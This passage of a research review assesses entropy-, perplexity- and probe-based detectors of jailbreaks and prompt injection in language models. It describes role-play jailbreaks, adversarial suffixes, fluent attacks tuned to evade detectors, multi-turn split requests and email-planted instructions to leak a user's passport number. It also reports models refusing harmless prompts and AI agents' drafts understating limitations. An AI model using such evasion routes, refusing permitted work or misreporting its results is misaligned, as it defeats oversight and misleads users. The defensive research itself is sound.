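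With longer training, the reward made the models more conservative, and they sometimes refused harmless questions. Their performance in mathematics also declined after an initial improvement. Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps to limit these effects. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for illegal "insider tips" on football betting for a story. The original model listed ordinary factors such as player injuries and coaching changes, while the trained model refused. The study includes no test like XSTest, so the number of such refusals is unknown. These refusals show that the reward can strengthen a confident response even where it is wrong. Applying the same reward to Vicuna, whose jailbroken answers are often its most confident ones, would test whether the reward can also strengthen harmful compliance.

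## Experiments that compare repeated answers

Semantic entropy comes from work on factual errors, but researchers have also applied it to harmful requests. It has done badly there, mainly because models tend to refuse such requests in much the same way every time.

### What five answers can reveal

Suppose that a detector samples five answers to a request, and that two refuse, two comply and one hedges, perhaps with vague help and a warning. Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the entropy is:

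−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.05 nats

The maximum score for five answers is 1.61, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning. Five refusals score zero, and so do five compliant answers with the same content. A threshold that flags the mixed set therefore flags neither uniform set, including the one in which the attack worked every time.

How often a jailbreak produces a mix of compliant answers and refusals depends on how reliable it is. If each answer complies with probability q and otherwise refuses, the chance that all five agree is q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵. That is 6% for a jailbreak that works half the time, 59% for one that works nine times in ten and 95% for one that works 99 times in a hundred. So the detector should be best at catching jailbreaks that often fail. This calculation assumes that the detector groups all compliant answers under one meaning. If it separates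 them, successful attacks will score higher, but so will harmless requests for long answers.

### The Consistency Confound

The most direct test of semantic entropy on jailbreaks is *The Consistency Confound*, a paper from the 2025 conference Agents4Science, which required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe how their system of AI agents produced it in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The agents started from the conflict hypothesis, that a jailbreak puts helpfulness in conflict with safety and so makes the model's answers inconsistent. In their example, a user asks for a weapon recipe in the form of a grandmother's story, and five answers would be expected to include refusals, compliance and remarks about fiction.

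The experiments used Llama and Qwen models and the public benchmarks JailbreakBench and HarmBench. They grouped answers by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) instead of checking whether the answers imply each other. Semantic entropy missed 85–98% of the cases it should have flagged. Simpler measures consistently did better, and the results depended heavily on the detector's settings. The paper attributes 73–97% of the misses to what it calls the consistency confound, in which a well-trained model gives nearly identical refusals and the detector treats the agreement as a sign of safety.

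Trehan and Chopra also list the hypotheses that the agents wrote beforehand, some of which are more specific than the tested results. The original hypothesis was that semantic entropy would beat a simple consistency measure by at least 0.1 in AUROC. When the first experiment failed, one of the agents changed the project's aim to explaining the failure. The revised hypotheses were that two simple baselines would do better: BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, and the variance of the answers' embeddings. They also included predictions that AUROC would fall below 0.55 after correcting for answer length and that Qwen2.5-72B would do worse than smaller models.

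Trehan and Chopra give no results for the last two predictions. The one about Qwen matters because it would test the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection". Even if confirmed, it would support that claim only weakly, because they planned to use a model's size as a stand-in for the strength of its safety training.

The definition of a miss also limits what the result shows. If a model refuses a harmful request five times out of five, the detector has missed a harmful prompt, but the user has received no harmful help. The plan describes the JailbreakBench test as a comparison of harmful and benign prompts and doesn't mention a jailbreak technique. If the experiment used plain harmful requests, one would expect uniform refusals, and the high miss rate is weak evidence about whether successful jailbreaks make a model's answers inconsistent.

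The revised plan defined the confound as a duplicate rate above 0.6 among the answers and no more than two groups. Five identical harmful answers would meet this definition, as would five identical refusals. The paper describes the misses as refusals, which is plausible for well-trained models, but the planned definition would not have established that.

### How the paper was made and reviewed

Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the idea for *The Consistency Confound* and planned the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra put the AI share at 95% or more for the design, execution and writing, and at 50–95% for the hypothesis. People chose which ideas to pursue, gave further prompts during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims.

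Some of the agents' mistakes could have affected the results. Claude Code at first ignored a field in HarmBench that holds the context for each request. The system also did not detect degenerate output until a person stepped in, and the early drafts understated the study's limitations. The final paper passed the conference's code audit and was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions.

Three AI reviewers and one human expert assessed the paper. One AI reviewer gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses. The other three reviewers rated it a borderline accept. They objected that the paper tested only one non-standard version of semantic entropy on few model families, and compared it mostly with simple baselines rather than with detectors that read the content of a prompt or answer. One of them also questioned how the agents had calibrated the detector. The human reviewer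 still credited the paper with finding "a clear and reproducible failure mode".

### How often models change their minds

An independent study supports the main finding. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model randomly picks less likely tokens. Another language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

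Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 answers, depending on the model. The five answers at a temperature of 1.0 match the procedure above most closely.

| Model | Answers that refused, all temperatures | Requests with the same label on all five answers, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 81.6% |
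| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 77.2% |

A detector that grouped the answers by these labels would measure zero entropy for 76–87% of the requests, so even a threshold just above zero would catch at most 24% of them. *The Consistency Confound* reported detection rates of 2–15% with a different grouping method, so the two studies broadly agree that most harmful requests do not produce mixed answers.

Larsen also found that requests the models complied with more often had less stable answers, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, so it supports the conflict hypothesis less than it appears to. When a model refuses most requests almost every time, any request that it sometimes answers must have a more mixed set of labels, although a request that it answered 20 times out of 20 would be perfectly stable. Stability is also a poor guide to which models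 are safe, since Gemma had the most stable answers and the lowest refusal rate.

The requests that got the least consistent answers were not the most dangerous ones. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned these categories by searching for keywords, so they are approximate, but the differences are large. Requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" also tended to be slightly more stable. A detector that looks for inconsistent answers would therefore flag requests for book passages more often than requests for help with hacking. This is probably because safety training gives clear guidance about obvious dangers and less about copyright.

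Larsen's study included no harmless prompts, so it can't give a false positive rate. Some of the label changes came from the measurement itself. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, 5–12% of requests changed label. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the computation and to inconsistent labelling by the judge.

### Why trained models repeat themselves

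After a model's initial training, developers usually adjust it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This process, called alignment, includes safety training. The proposed explanation for uniform refusals is that alignment concentrates a model's probability on a narrow set of responses. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) also reports that aligned models often produce answers with little variety.

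The most detailed measurements come from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), but they concern factual errors, not attacks. Liu repeatedly sampled Qwen3-14B's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which every answer had the same meaning. In a test with 50 questions and five answers to each, the share was 62% at a temperature of 0.3. More randomness helped, but the share was still 38% at a temperature of 1.5.

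When a model gives the same answer every time, semantic entropy is zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is therefore a tie, and because AUROC counts a tie as half, the score is exactly 0.5. Token entropy still varies between these questions. Its AUROC reached 0.60 on those whose ten answers all had the same meaning by Liu's word-overlap measure, which is better than guessing but weak. The same calculation would apply to a set of prompts that a model always refuses or always complies with.

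The share of uniform questions depends heavily on how the detector groups the answers. On all 790 questions, with ten answers each, Liu found that 40% were uniform when answers were grouped by overlapping pairs of words and 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. On a subset of 200, the original method, which groups answers by implication, gave 6–9%, while word overlap gave 28.5%.

That last comparison weakens Liu's explanation. The original method split the answers to a typical question into about five groups, and more than nine-tenths of the questions had several groups. Uniform answers therefore can't explain why its AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.50–0.51. The method may have separated paraphrases of the same answer, as Liu suggests, or the remaining variety may have had little to do with errors. In either case, more varied answers would not necessarily make semantic entropy useful.

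Even methods of the same type can disagree. With Mistral-7B, one embedding model found a single meaning in the answers to 78% of 50 questions and another found one in 92%, while word overlap found one in 1% of a larger set. The number of groups one embedding model found for a question was almost uncorrelated with the number the other found (0.03). This is evidence that the score for any one question is unreliable, which is a problem for a detector because it has to classify prompts one at a time. Liu presents it as independent confirmation that uniform answers are common, but it supports that conclusion less well.

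Comparing versions of the same model gives a clearer view of what causes uniform answers. When answers were grouped by word overlap, Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers to 1% of 200 questions before alignment and 28.5% after it. The average number of groups among ten answers fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Liu also tested the intermediate stages of a model built on Mistral. Its share of questions with uniform answers rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example conversations, then to 4% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Other aligned models had rates between 0.5% and 5.5%, so the large effect appeared in only one of the families tested. None of these comparisons separates the effect of safety training from that of the rest of alignment.

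Answer length also affects how uniform the answers are. Out of 50 questions, 32% had uniform answers when Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, but only 8% did when the limit was 200, partly because longer texts overlap less. Refusals are usually shorter than harmful instructions, so length alone may raise semantic entropy when a model complies, without any conflict in the model.

### Comparing answers with expected refusals

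Another weakness of grouping answers by their embeddings is that embeddings can miss negation. "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *NegBLEURT Forest* when they tested whether successful attacks produce inconsistent answers. They made small changes to 161 harmful prompts, collected ten answers to each version and measured how similar the answers were. Embedding similarity did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. NegBLEURT, a similarity score designed to notice negation, separated them more clearly, but the two groups still overlapped. The embeddings used in *The Consistency Confound* could have hidden some real disagreements in the same way.

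Sleem and colleagues' final detector picks out the sentence in an answer that most resembles a refusal and compares it with about 50 stock refusals, using both embeddings and NegBLEURT. An outlier-detection algorithm then flags the answer if that sentence doesn't fit among the stock refusals. The detector no longer measures whether a model's answers agree with one another.

NegBLEURT Forest's accuracy was 89% on Llama 2 7B and 90% on Gemma 2 9B. Another method, which alters the prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the answers, scored 58% on Llama 2 but 99% on Gemma. When a quarter of the prompt was rearranged, the voting method's accuracy on Gemma dropped to 60%, while NegBLEURT Forest scored 88%. NegBLEURT Forest was therefore more consistent across these conditions, though not always more accurate.

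All 161 prompts in the collection were harmful, so an answer that wasn't a refusal was very likely to be harmful compliance. On ordinary traffic, the detector would presumably also flag a cake recipe, because it looks nothing like a stock refusal. The method could help researchers count successful attacks in a test, but to work as a filter it would need another way to tell whether a request was harmful.

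### Adding safety to the entropy score

*Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports much better results with a method that builds on semantic entropy. Yigit and colleagues sampled several answers to each training prompt, grouped them by meaning, and calculated an entropy score that takes safety into account. They then trained probes to predict this score before the model generates any answer. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, as input. The finished detector needs no sampling and uses about a hundredth of the computation of methods that sample several answers to each prompt.

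A test of the method used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts. The best probes, which combine hidden states from several layers, had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Labelling every prompt as harmful would have been right 58% of the time, so the uneven numbers of prompts don't explain the high accuracy.

The safety weighting could explain it, however. Unweighted entropy is zero both for five identical refusals and for five identical answers to a harmless question, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly couldn't distinguish the two. As a simplified example, if the score were the entropy plus the share of answers that refuse, five identical refusals would score 1 and five identical harmless answers would score 0, entirely because of the refusals. A probe trained on such a score would mostly learn to predict whether the model will refuse. Yigit and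 colleagues use a different weighting, but any weighting that distinguishes the two cases has to add information about safety that the entropy lacks.

Training one probe on unweighted entropy and another on the safety information alone would show how much each contributes. The abstract doesn't include this comparison. Unweighted semantic entropy did poorly in *The Consistency Confound*, so the safety weighting probably accounts for most of the probe's performance, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

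Despite its accuracy, the probe could also produce too many false positives for a filter. If its error rate were the same on harmful and benign prompts, it would flag 3.3% of benign prompts, which is high for a service where attacks are rare. The rate could be higher on hard negatives, because a probe trained on harmful and benign prompts can learn to recognise dangerous topics in addition to predicting the model's likely response.

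## Measurements of uncertainty inside the network

Perplexity and token entropy use only the last step of a model's computation. Several research groups have looked for signs of danger in the earlier steps, where the model processes every token many times. Some of their scores separate harmful requests from everyday prompts almost perfectly, but the most closely studied one does worse than guessing when the harmless prompts are about sensitive topics.

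### Layers and the logit lens

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token of a text, the model keeps a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds an update to these numbers, based partly on the hidden states of the preceding tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score by comparing the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for that token. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

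The logit lens applies this last step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, credit the idea to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist and write it as:

p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state from the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and W contains the stored lists for all the tokens. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results so that they add up to 1.

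Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens with the stored lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and we leave out the rescaling. A hidden state of (0.5, 0.5) at a middle layer gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These become probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, with an entropy of 1.02 nats. A hidden state of (2, 1) at the last layer gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.64 nats. The entropy is lower at the last layer because most of the probability is now on one token.

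The lens is imprecise because training prepares only the last layer's hidden states for this step. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) points out that a layer can contain the right answer even when the lens fails to find it. A classifier trained on that layer's hidden states might still find it.

### Entropy along a prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used the lens to compute entropy at each token of a prompt, at eight layers, before the model wrote any answer. They compared scores based on the level of entropy, such as its mean, with scores based on its trend along the prompt. Their best trend score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

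If that direction is downward and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 nats, three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75. Another trend score, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of tokens instead of only neighbours. Entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. Reversing the order of the entropies would leave the mean at 3.7 nats but reduce monotonicity to 0.25.

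The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the everyday prompts from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful set with each everyday set gives six pairs. The harmless prompts of JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests, served as hard negatives. The table gives AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Score and comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
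|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, average of six everyday pairs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, average of six everyday pairs | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| Mean entropy, UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Monotonicity, average with hard negatives | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

On everyday prompts, the trend in entropy is a better and steadier guide than the mean, but its direction depends on the model. Entropy tends to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction for each model from held-out data, so an operator would need labelled examples even though the method trains no classifier. Confidence in the first token of an answer also pointed in opposite directions on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

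The harmful datasets consist mostly of plain harmful requests, although the paper's subtitle is *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics*. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt produced harmful compliance. According to the model names they list, Llama and Gemma were base versions, which lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so the trends in those two models can hardly reflect hesitation about refusing. They name ambiguity, tokenisation and prompt length among the things that affect their score, and do not claim that it measures a model's lack of knowledge.

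### The collapse on hard negatives

An AUROC of 0.348 means that the harmless prompt received a more suspicious score than the harmful one in about 65% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score captures "structural prompt composition rather than semantic harmfulness". They call the result a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most prompts in normal use are routine requests. They think the score compares a prompt with a chosen set of harmless ones and cannot identify malicious content by itself.

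In their appendix, they give more weight to topic and wording. For example, a harmless request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste had a τ of −0.667, a strong downward trend. The experiment can't separate the effects of topic and structure, but either way the score rose this far for a harmless request, so it is not detecting harm.

Under both explanations, the harmless and harmful prompts overlap, which should bring AUROC towards 0.5. But with StrongREJECT as the harmful set, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen, so it separated the two sets well but in the wrong direction. Something other than harm must differ strongly between the sets, and length and format are the obvious candidates.

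Nikolenko and colleagues do not report matching the datasets for length or format. Length matters for monotonicity because the share varies more in short prompts, so a prompt with only a few steps can easily get an extreme share by chance. Format seems to matter too. At the best layer for each model, the average entropy of a prompt's first three tokens had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama, 0.93 on Qwen and 0.86 on Gemma. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, and most requests have not mentioned anything harmful by the third token, so the datasets probably differ in how their prompts begin.

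The highest entropy in the prompt, measured at the earliest layer, scored 0.930 on Llama, about as high as monotonicity at the main layer. At that depth the hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself, and a longer prompt has more chances to include a token with a high value. These appendix figures may be somewhat inflated, because none is below 0.5, even for a score that the main results put at 0.458. This suggests that the appendix reports each comparison in whichever direction worked better. Even if inflated, the figures would still be evidence that simple differences between the datasets can separate them.

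The appendix also weakens the paper's claim that the level of entropy carries little information. At the final layer, where the lens gives roughly the model's ordinary predictions, mean entropy scored 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, but only 0.638 on Gemma. The signal also appears outside the middle of the network, since monotonicity on Llama reached 0.931 by layer 4. Kendall's τ fits the paper's account better on Gemma, where it dropped from 0.796 at the main layer to 0.458 at the last, but on Qwen it fell by only 0.009.

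### Attention entropy as a control signal

Attention is the mechanism by which a token's hidden state takes in information from other tokens. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use its entropy to decide when to interfere with a model's computation as it writes an answer. At each token, the model divides a total weight of 1 among the K most recent tokens, and the normalised entropy of those weights is:

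H = −(1 / ln K) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four tokens, equal weights give an entropy of 1. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, because nearly all the weight is on one token. As with the attention entropy in MirrorShield, a high value doesn't imply that the model is unsure what to write.

TERM measures this entropy at the end of the prompt and then tracks how far it rises above that baseline during the answer. It divides the rise by its typical recent size and converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1. A smoothed version of the activation, C, controls how much of one layer's update the model keeps:

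ω = 1 − 9C, but never below −1

The main tests on Llama use the value 9. When C is 0, ω is 1 and the update is unchanged. The update disappears when C is 0.11 and is fully reversed once C reaches 0.22. A single step with full activation raises C from 0 to 0.5, so in practice the control works almost like a switch.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of jailbreak and on harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest, which look dangerous.

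| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 68.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.7% | 79.1% | 2.9% | 7.4% |

The results on the first three models are strong, and better than those of the seven other defences in the main comparison. The gains on the two Qwen3 models are much smaller, and they are net of some losses. On Qwen3 14B, 15.9% of all attack prompts succeeded without TERM and failed with it, but another 8.6% succeeded only with TERM.

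It is harder to say how much of the protection comes from entropy. When Dang and colleagues let TERM weaken the update but not reverse it, Llama blocked 41.7% of the attacks, hardly more than with no defence. Without the prompt baseline, it still blocked 93.7% but refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts. So the reversal stops the attacks, and comparing entropy with the baseline helps Llama avoid refusing harmless prompts. All four versions in this experiment used attention entropy as the trigger, so the experiment didn't test whether a different trigger would work as well.

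A separate experiment tested how well possible triggers detected jailbreaks, without intervening in the answers. It used 650 jailbreak prompts and the 550 harmless prompts for each of three models, with thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. Within the first 32 tokens, attention entropy caught 75% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.1% of the harmless prompts. Token entropy caught 16% of the jailbreaks. The harmless prompts used vocabulary similar to that of harmful ones but were not written in a jailbreak format, so the format may explain part of attention entropy's success.

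The control signal C caught almost none of the jailbreaks when high values triggered the alarm, which is how TERM uses it. The same signal caught 77% when Dang and colleagues used labelled examples to decide whether high or low values should trigger the alarm. TERM's success in blocking attacks is therefore not evidence that a rise in attention entropy identifies a jailbreak. Dang and colleagues warn that harmless text can also keep the signal high and that the signal should not be treated as a label of harmfulness.

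The result can depend on which harmless prompts are used, as with Nikolenko and colleagues' trend score. At the best layers, attention entropy separated AdvBench from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an AUROC close to 1. When AdvBench was compared with a set of harmless instructions instead, the AUROC was near or below 0.5 at many layers.

### Detectors trained on hidden states

Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) found in *Furina* that a model's output can become more uncertain while its internal safety signals fall. A detector can also look for such signals directly, using a probe trained on hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts. In principle this makes entropy redundant, because the logit lens computes entropy from the hidden state, which already contains all the information in it. But a probe learns from thousands of numbers and may pick up accidental differences between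 the harmful and harmless training prompts, so a single well-chosen number, such as entropy, could still do better on new prompts.

Liu, He and colleagues introduce Sentinel, a detector of this kind, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small classifier on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer. They then pick five to eight layers that perform well without duplicating one another, and train a final classifier on those layers together.

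Liu and colleagues argue that a jailbroken model often still distinguishes harmful requests internally but doesn't act on the distinction. In their tests, framing a request as fiction or role-play reduced refusals by 41%, while the performance of probes in the middle layers dropped by only 6%. If that holds generally, hidden states would be most useful where the model's refusals fail. They add that a probe can find a difference that the model doesn't use.

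Sentinel's average accuracy over four test sets ranged from 90.5% to 93.7%, depending on the model. But its training data were very narrow: 1,000 harmful prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless machine-written sentences about the warmth of home life. Three of the four test sets also consist of prompts for image generators.

The remaining test set mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84% with every model, but a program that flagged everything would have done equally well, because about 84% of the texts are harmful. The published precision and recall imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts, and about 96% of them on Llama 3.1 8B. The same detector flagged 91% of a set described as 5,000 jailbreak prompts, but that set had no harmless prompts for comparison, so the result is little evidence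 that the detector can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC on the mixed set was between 0.60 and 0.78 in the main results, so a better threshold would help, though not enough to make the detector reliable.

Liu and colleagues also attacked Sentinel with full knowledge of how it works. Their attack evaded a one-layer version every time, after 13 search steps on average, and the full version in up to 58% of cases. The attack failed when they required it to keep its hidden states close to those of a refused request. An attacker has no reason to accept that restriction, so the 58% is the more relevant figure.

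Like Sentinel, many probes perform poorly on unfamiliar text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. It concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude much the same about their entropy score.

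### Comparisons between uncertainty and hidden states

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, come closest to a direct comparison for harmful requests. They ran a windowed filter based on token probabilities, a probe on a middle layer and a guard model on the same 100 requests. Each request appeared in plain form, with one fixed adversarial suffix, and inside a fluent prompt that an automated search had tailored to the detector. The table gives the share of requests each detector blocked.

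| Detector | Plain request | With suffix | Fluent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed filter, either model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe, Vicuna 7B | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe, Llama 2 7B | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Guard model, either model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The probe detected most plain harmful requests, which the filter cannot do. On Vicuna, the filter detected the suffixes that the probe missed, so a measure of surprise helped even alongside a detector with access to hidden states. The hidden states may well have contained the information needed to detect those suffixes, but this probe had not learned to use it. Neither detector stopped any of the fluent attacks on Vicuna. The search had moved the probe's scores for these attacks into the range of harmless prompts, although the probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93.

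The probe's sensitivity to plain requests also led it to block harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds for the filter and the probe so that each blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. On 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful requests, Vicuna refused 8% with or without the filter, but 26% went unanswered when the probe was added. A probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had probably learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

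This experiment used the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, not entropy at intermediate layers. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared intermediate-layer entropy with a hidden-state probe on the same harmful requests. Nikolenko and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, along with comparisons against perplexity and prompt length.

For factual errors, however, a detector trained on entropy has outperformed one trained on hidden states. TriLens applies the logit lens at three places in every layer and gives the resulting entropies, 84 to 126 numbers in all, to a small classifier. Yang and colleagues tested how well it distinguished supported answers from false ones, using three models and four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.91, against 0.77 for SAPLMA, an earlier detector that trains on the hidden states themselves, and was higher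 in 11 of the 12 tests. A few entropies per layer can therefore be easier to learn from than the full hidden state, at least when the training and test questions come from the same dataset.

Entropy is well suited to detecting false answers, because a model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several candidates. But a model may know every fact it needs to answer a harmful request. To find out whether the advantage carries over to harmful requests, researchers would have to train both kinds of detector on the same requests, then test them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and come from a different source.

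## Audits with hand-written jailbreaks and realistic traffic

The people who build a detector usually also choose the attacks and harmless prompts used to test it. Other researchers have since tested finished filters on different material, such as jailbreaks copied from online forums and instructions hidden in emails. Perplexity filters missed nearly all the readable attacks in these audits. Content classifiers caught far more, though they also raise false alarms. Two large developers now describe safeguards built on such classifiers.

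### Jailbreaks collected from public sources

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit that Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy released in August 2026, tested six defences against 100 jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The auditors took most of them from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord servers and academic papers, and wrote the rest themselves. The prompts use role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They were not tailored to any defence, so a filter that misses them fails even against attackers who don't know it exists.

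Six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters answered the prompts: Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6. They ran on a local workstation, without the moderation that a commercial service adds. The perplexity filter followed Alon and Kamfonas's approach, with a sliding window of ten tokens. Testing 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records, and the filter flagged none of them. A version of Llama Guard classified the jailbreak as successful in 346 records (11.5%), and three people checked a sample of its verdicts.

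The total of 3,000 overstates the evidence because it counts the same 100 prompts repeatedly. A prompt's perplexity under a fixed scoring model is the same whichever chatbot answers it, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four. All 100 prompts passed the filter at its strictest threshold. This agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's own test, in which their classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks.

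It is unclear how strict that version was. Its thresholds were 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Most English prose would have a perplexity above 10, so these can hardly be ordinary perplexities and are probably multiples of a normal value that the audit doesn't specify. The audit also mentions a token-ratio rule, without defining it, that caught 803 records (26.8%) whose perplexity raised no alarm. It counts these separately from the 346 successes and doesn't report how many would have succeeded without the rule. The audit didn't test the filter on harmless prompts, so the rule may recognise jailbreaks or may flag about a quarter of all prompts, harmful or not.

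The choice of model affected the success rate much more than the filter did. Granite accounts for 260 of the 346 successes and Phi-4 for another 55. With no defence, Granite complied with 56 of the 100 prompts and Phi-4 with 24, while the other four models refused them all. The success rate against Gemma rose from 0% to 5% with the filter in place. A filter that only blocks prompts can't cause a rise, so the figures also contain some variation between runs.

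### What "inverted" perplexity means

A perplexity filter works only if attacks score higher than harmless prompts. In the audit, this boundary was inverted, meaning that the jailbreaks scored at or below the level of harmless text. If harmless prompts typically had a perplexity of 40 and role-play jailbreaks 25, a threshold of 30 would flag most of the harmless prompts and miss most of the jailbreaks. Lowering it to 20 would catch the jailbreaks but also flag nearly all the harmless prompts. The filter's AUROC would be below 0.5.

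The audit gives no perplexity figures for either group, so its zero detections show only that the jailbreaks stayed below the thresholds. NVIDIA's documentation offers some support for the idea that jailbreaks have lower perplexity than other prompts. Its rule divides length by perplexity, and the median score is 47.3 for jailbreaks and 2.4 for other prompts. Length must explain part of this gap, since many jailbreaks contain a long story before the request. Reversing the filter would not solve the problem, because the highest score in the collection, 3,419, belonged to a prompt labelled as harmless.

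*Breaking the Assumptions* also tested a monitor that keeps the same kind of running total as CPD Online, but adds up a harmfulness score for each turn instead of token entropy. The attacks spread a harmful request over four turns, and 2,526 of 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of these and 15.1% of the others, so an alarm was not a useful sign that an attack would succeed. Each turn looked harmless by itself, so the running total stayed low. The paper calls the 15.1% a false positive rate, but those conversations were failed attacks, not harmless ones.

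### Instructions hidden in data

Attackers can also plant instructions in the emails that an assistant reads for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, tested whether a perplexity filter could detect them. The planted text was meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved text, and its threshold was set to flag 1% of a collection of harmless emails.

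Google DeepMind generated the planted instructions with three methods. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable text. The table shows the share of planted instructions that the filter detected on two versions of Gemini 1.5. It also gives the share for self-reflection, in which Gemini checks whether the text contains a planted instruction.

| | Perplexity, Flash | Perplexity, Pro | Self-reflection, Flash | Self-reflection, Pro |
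|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 75% | 68.75% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% | 65.1% | 100% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% | 88.4% | 98.7% |
| Harmless emails flagged | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

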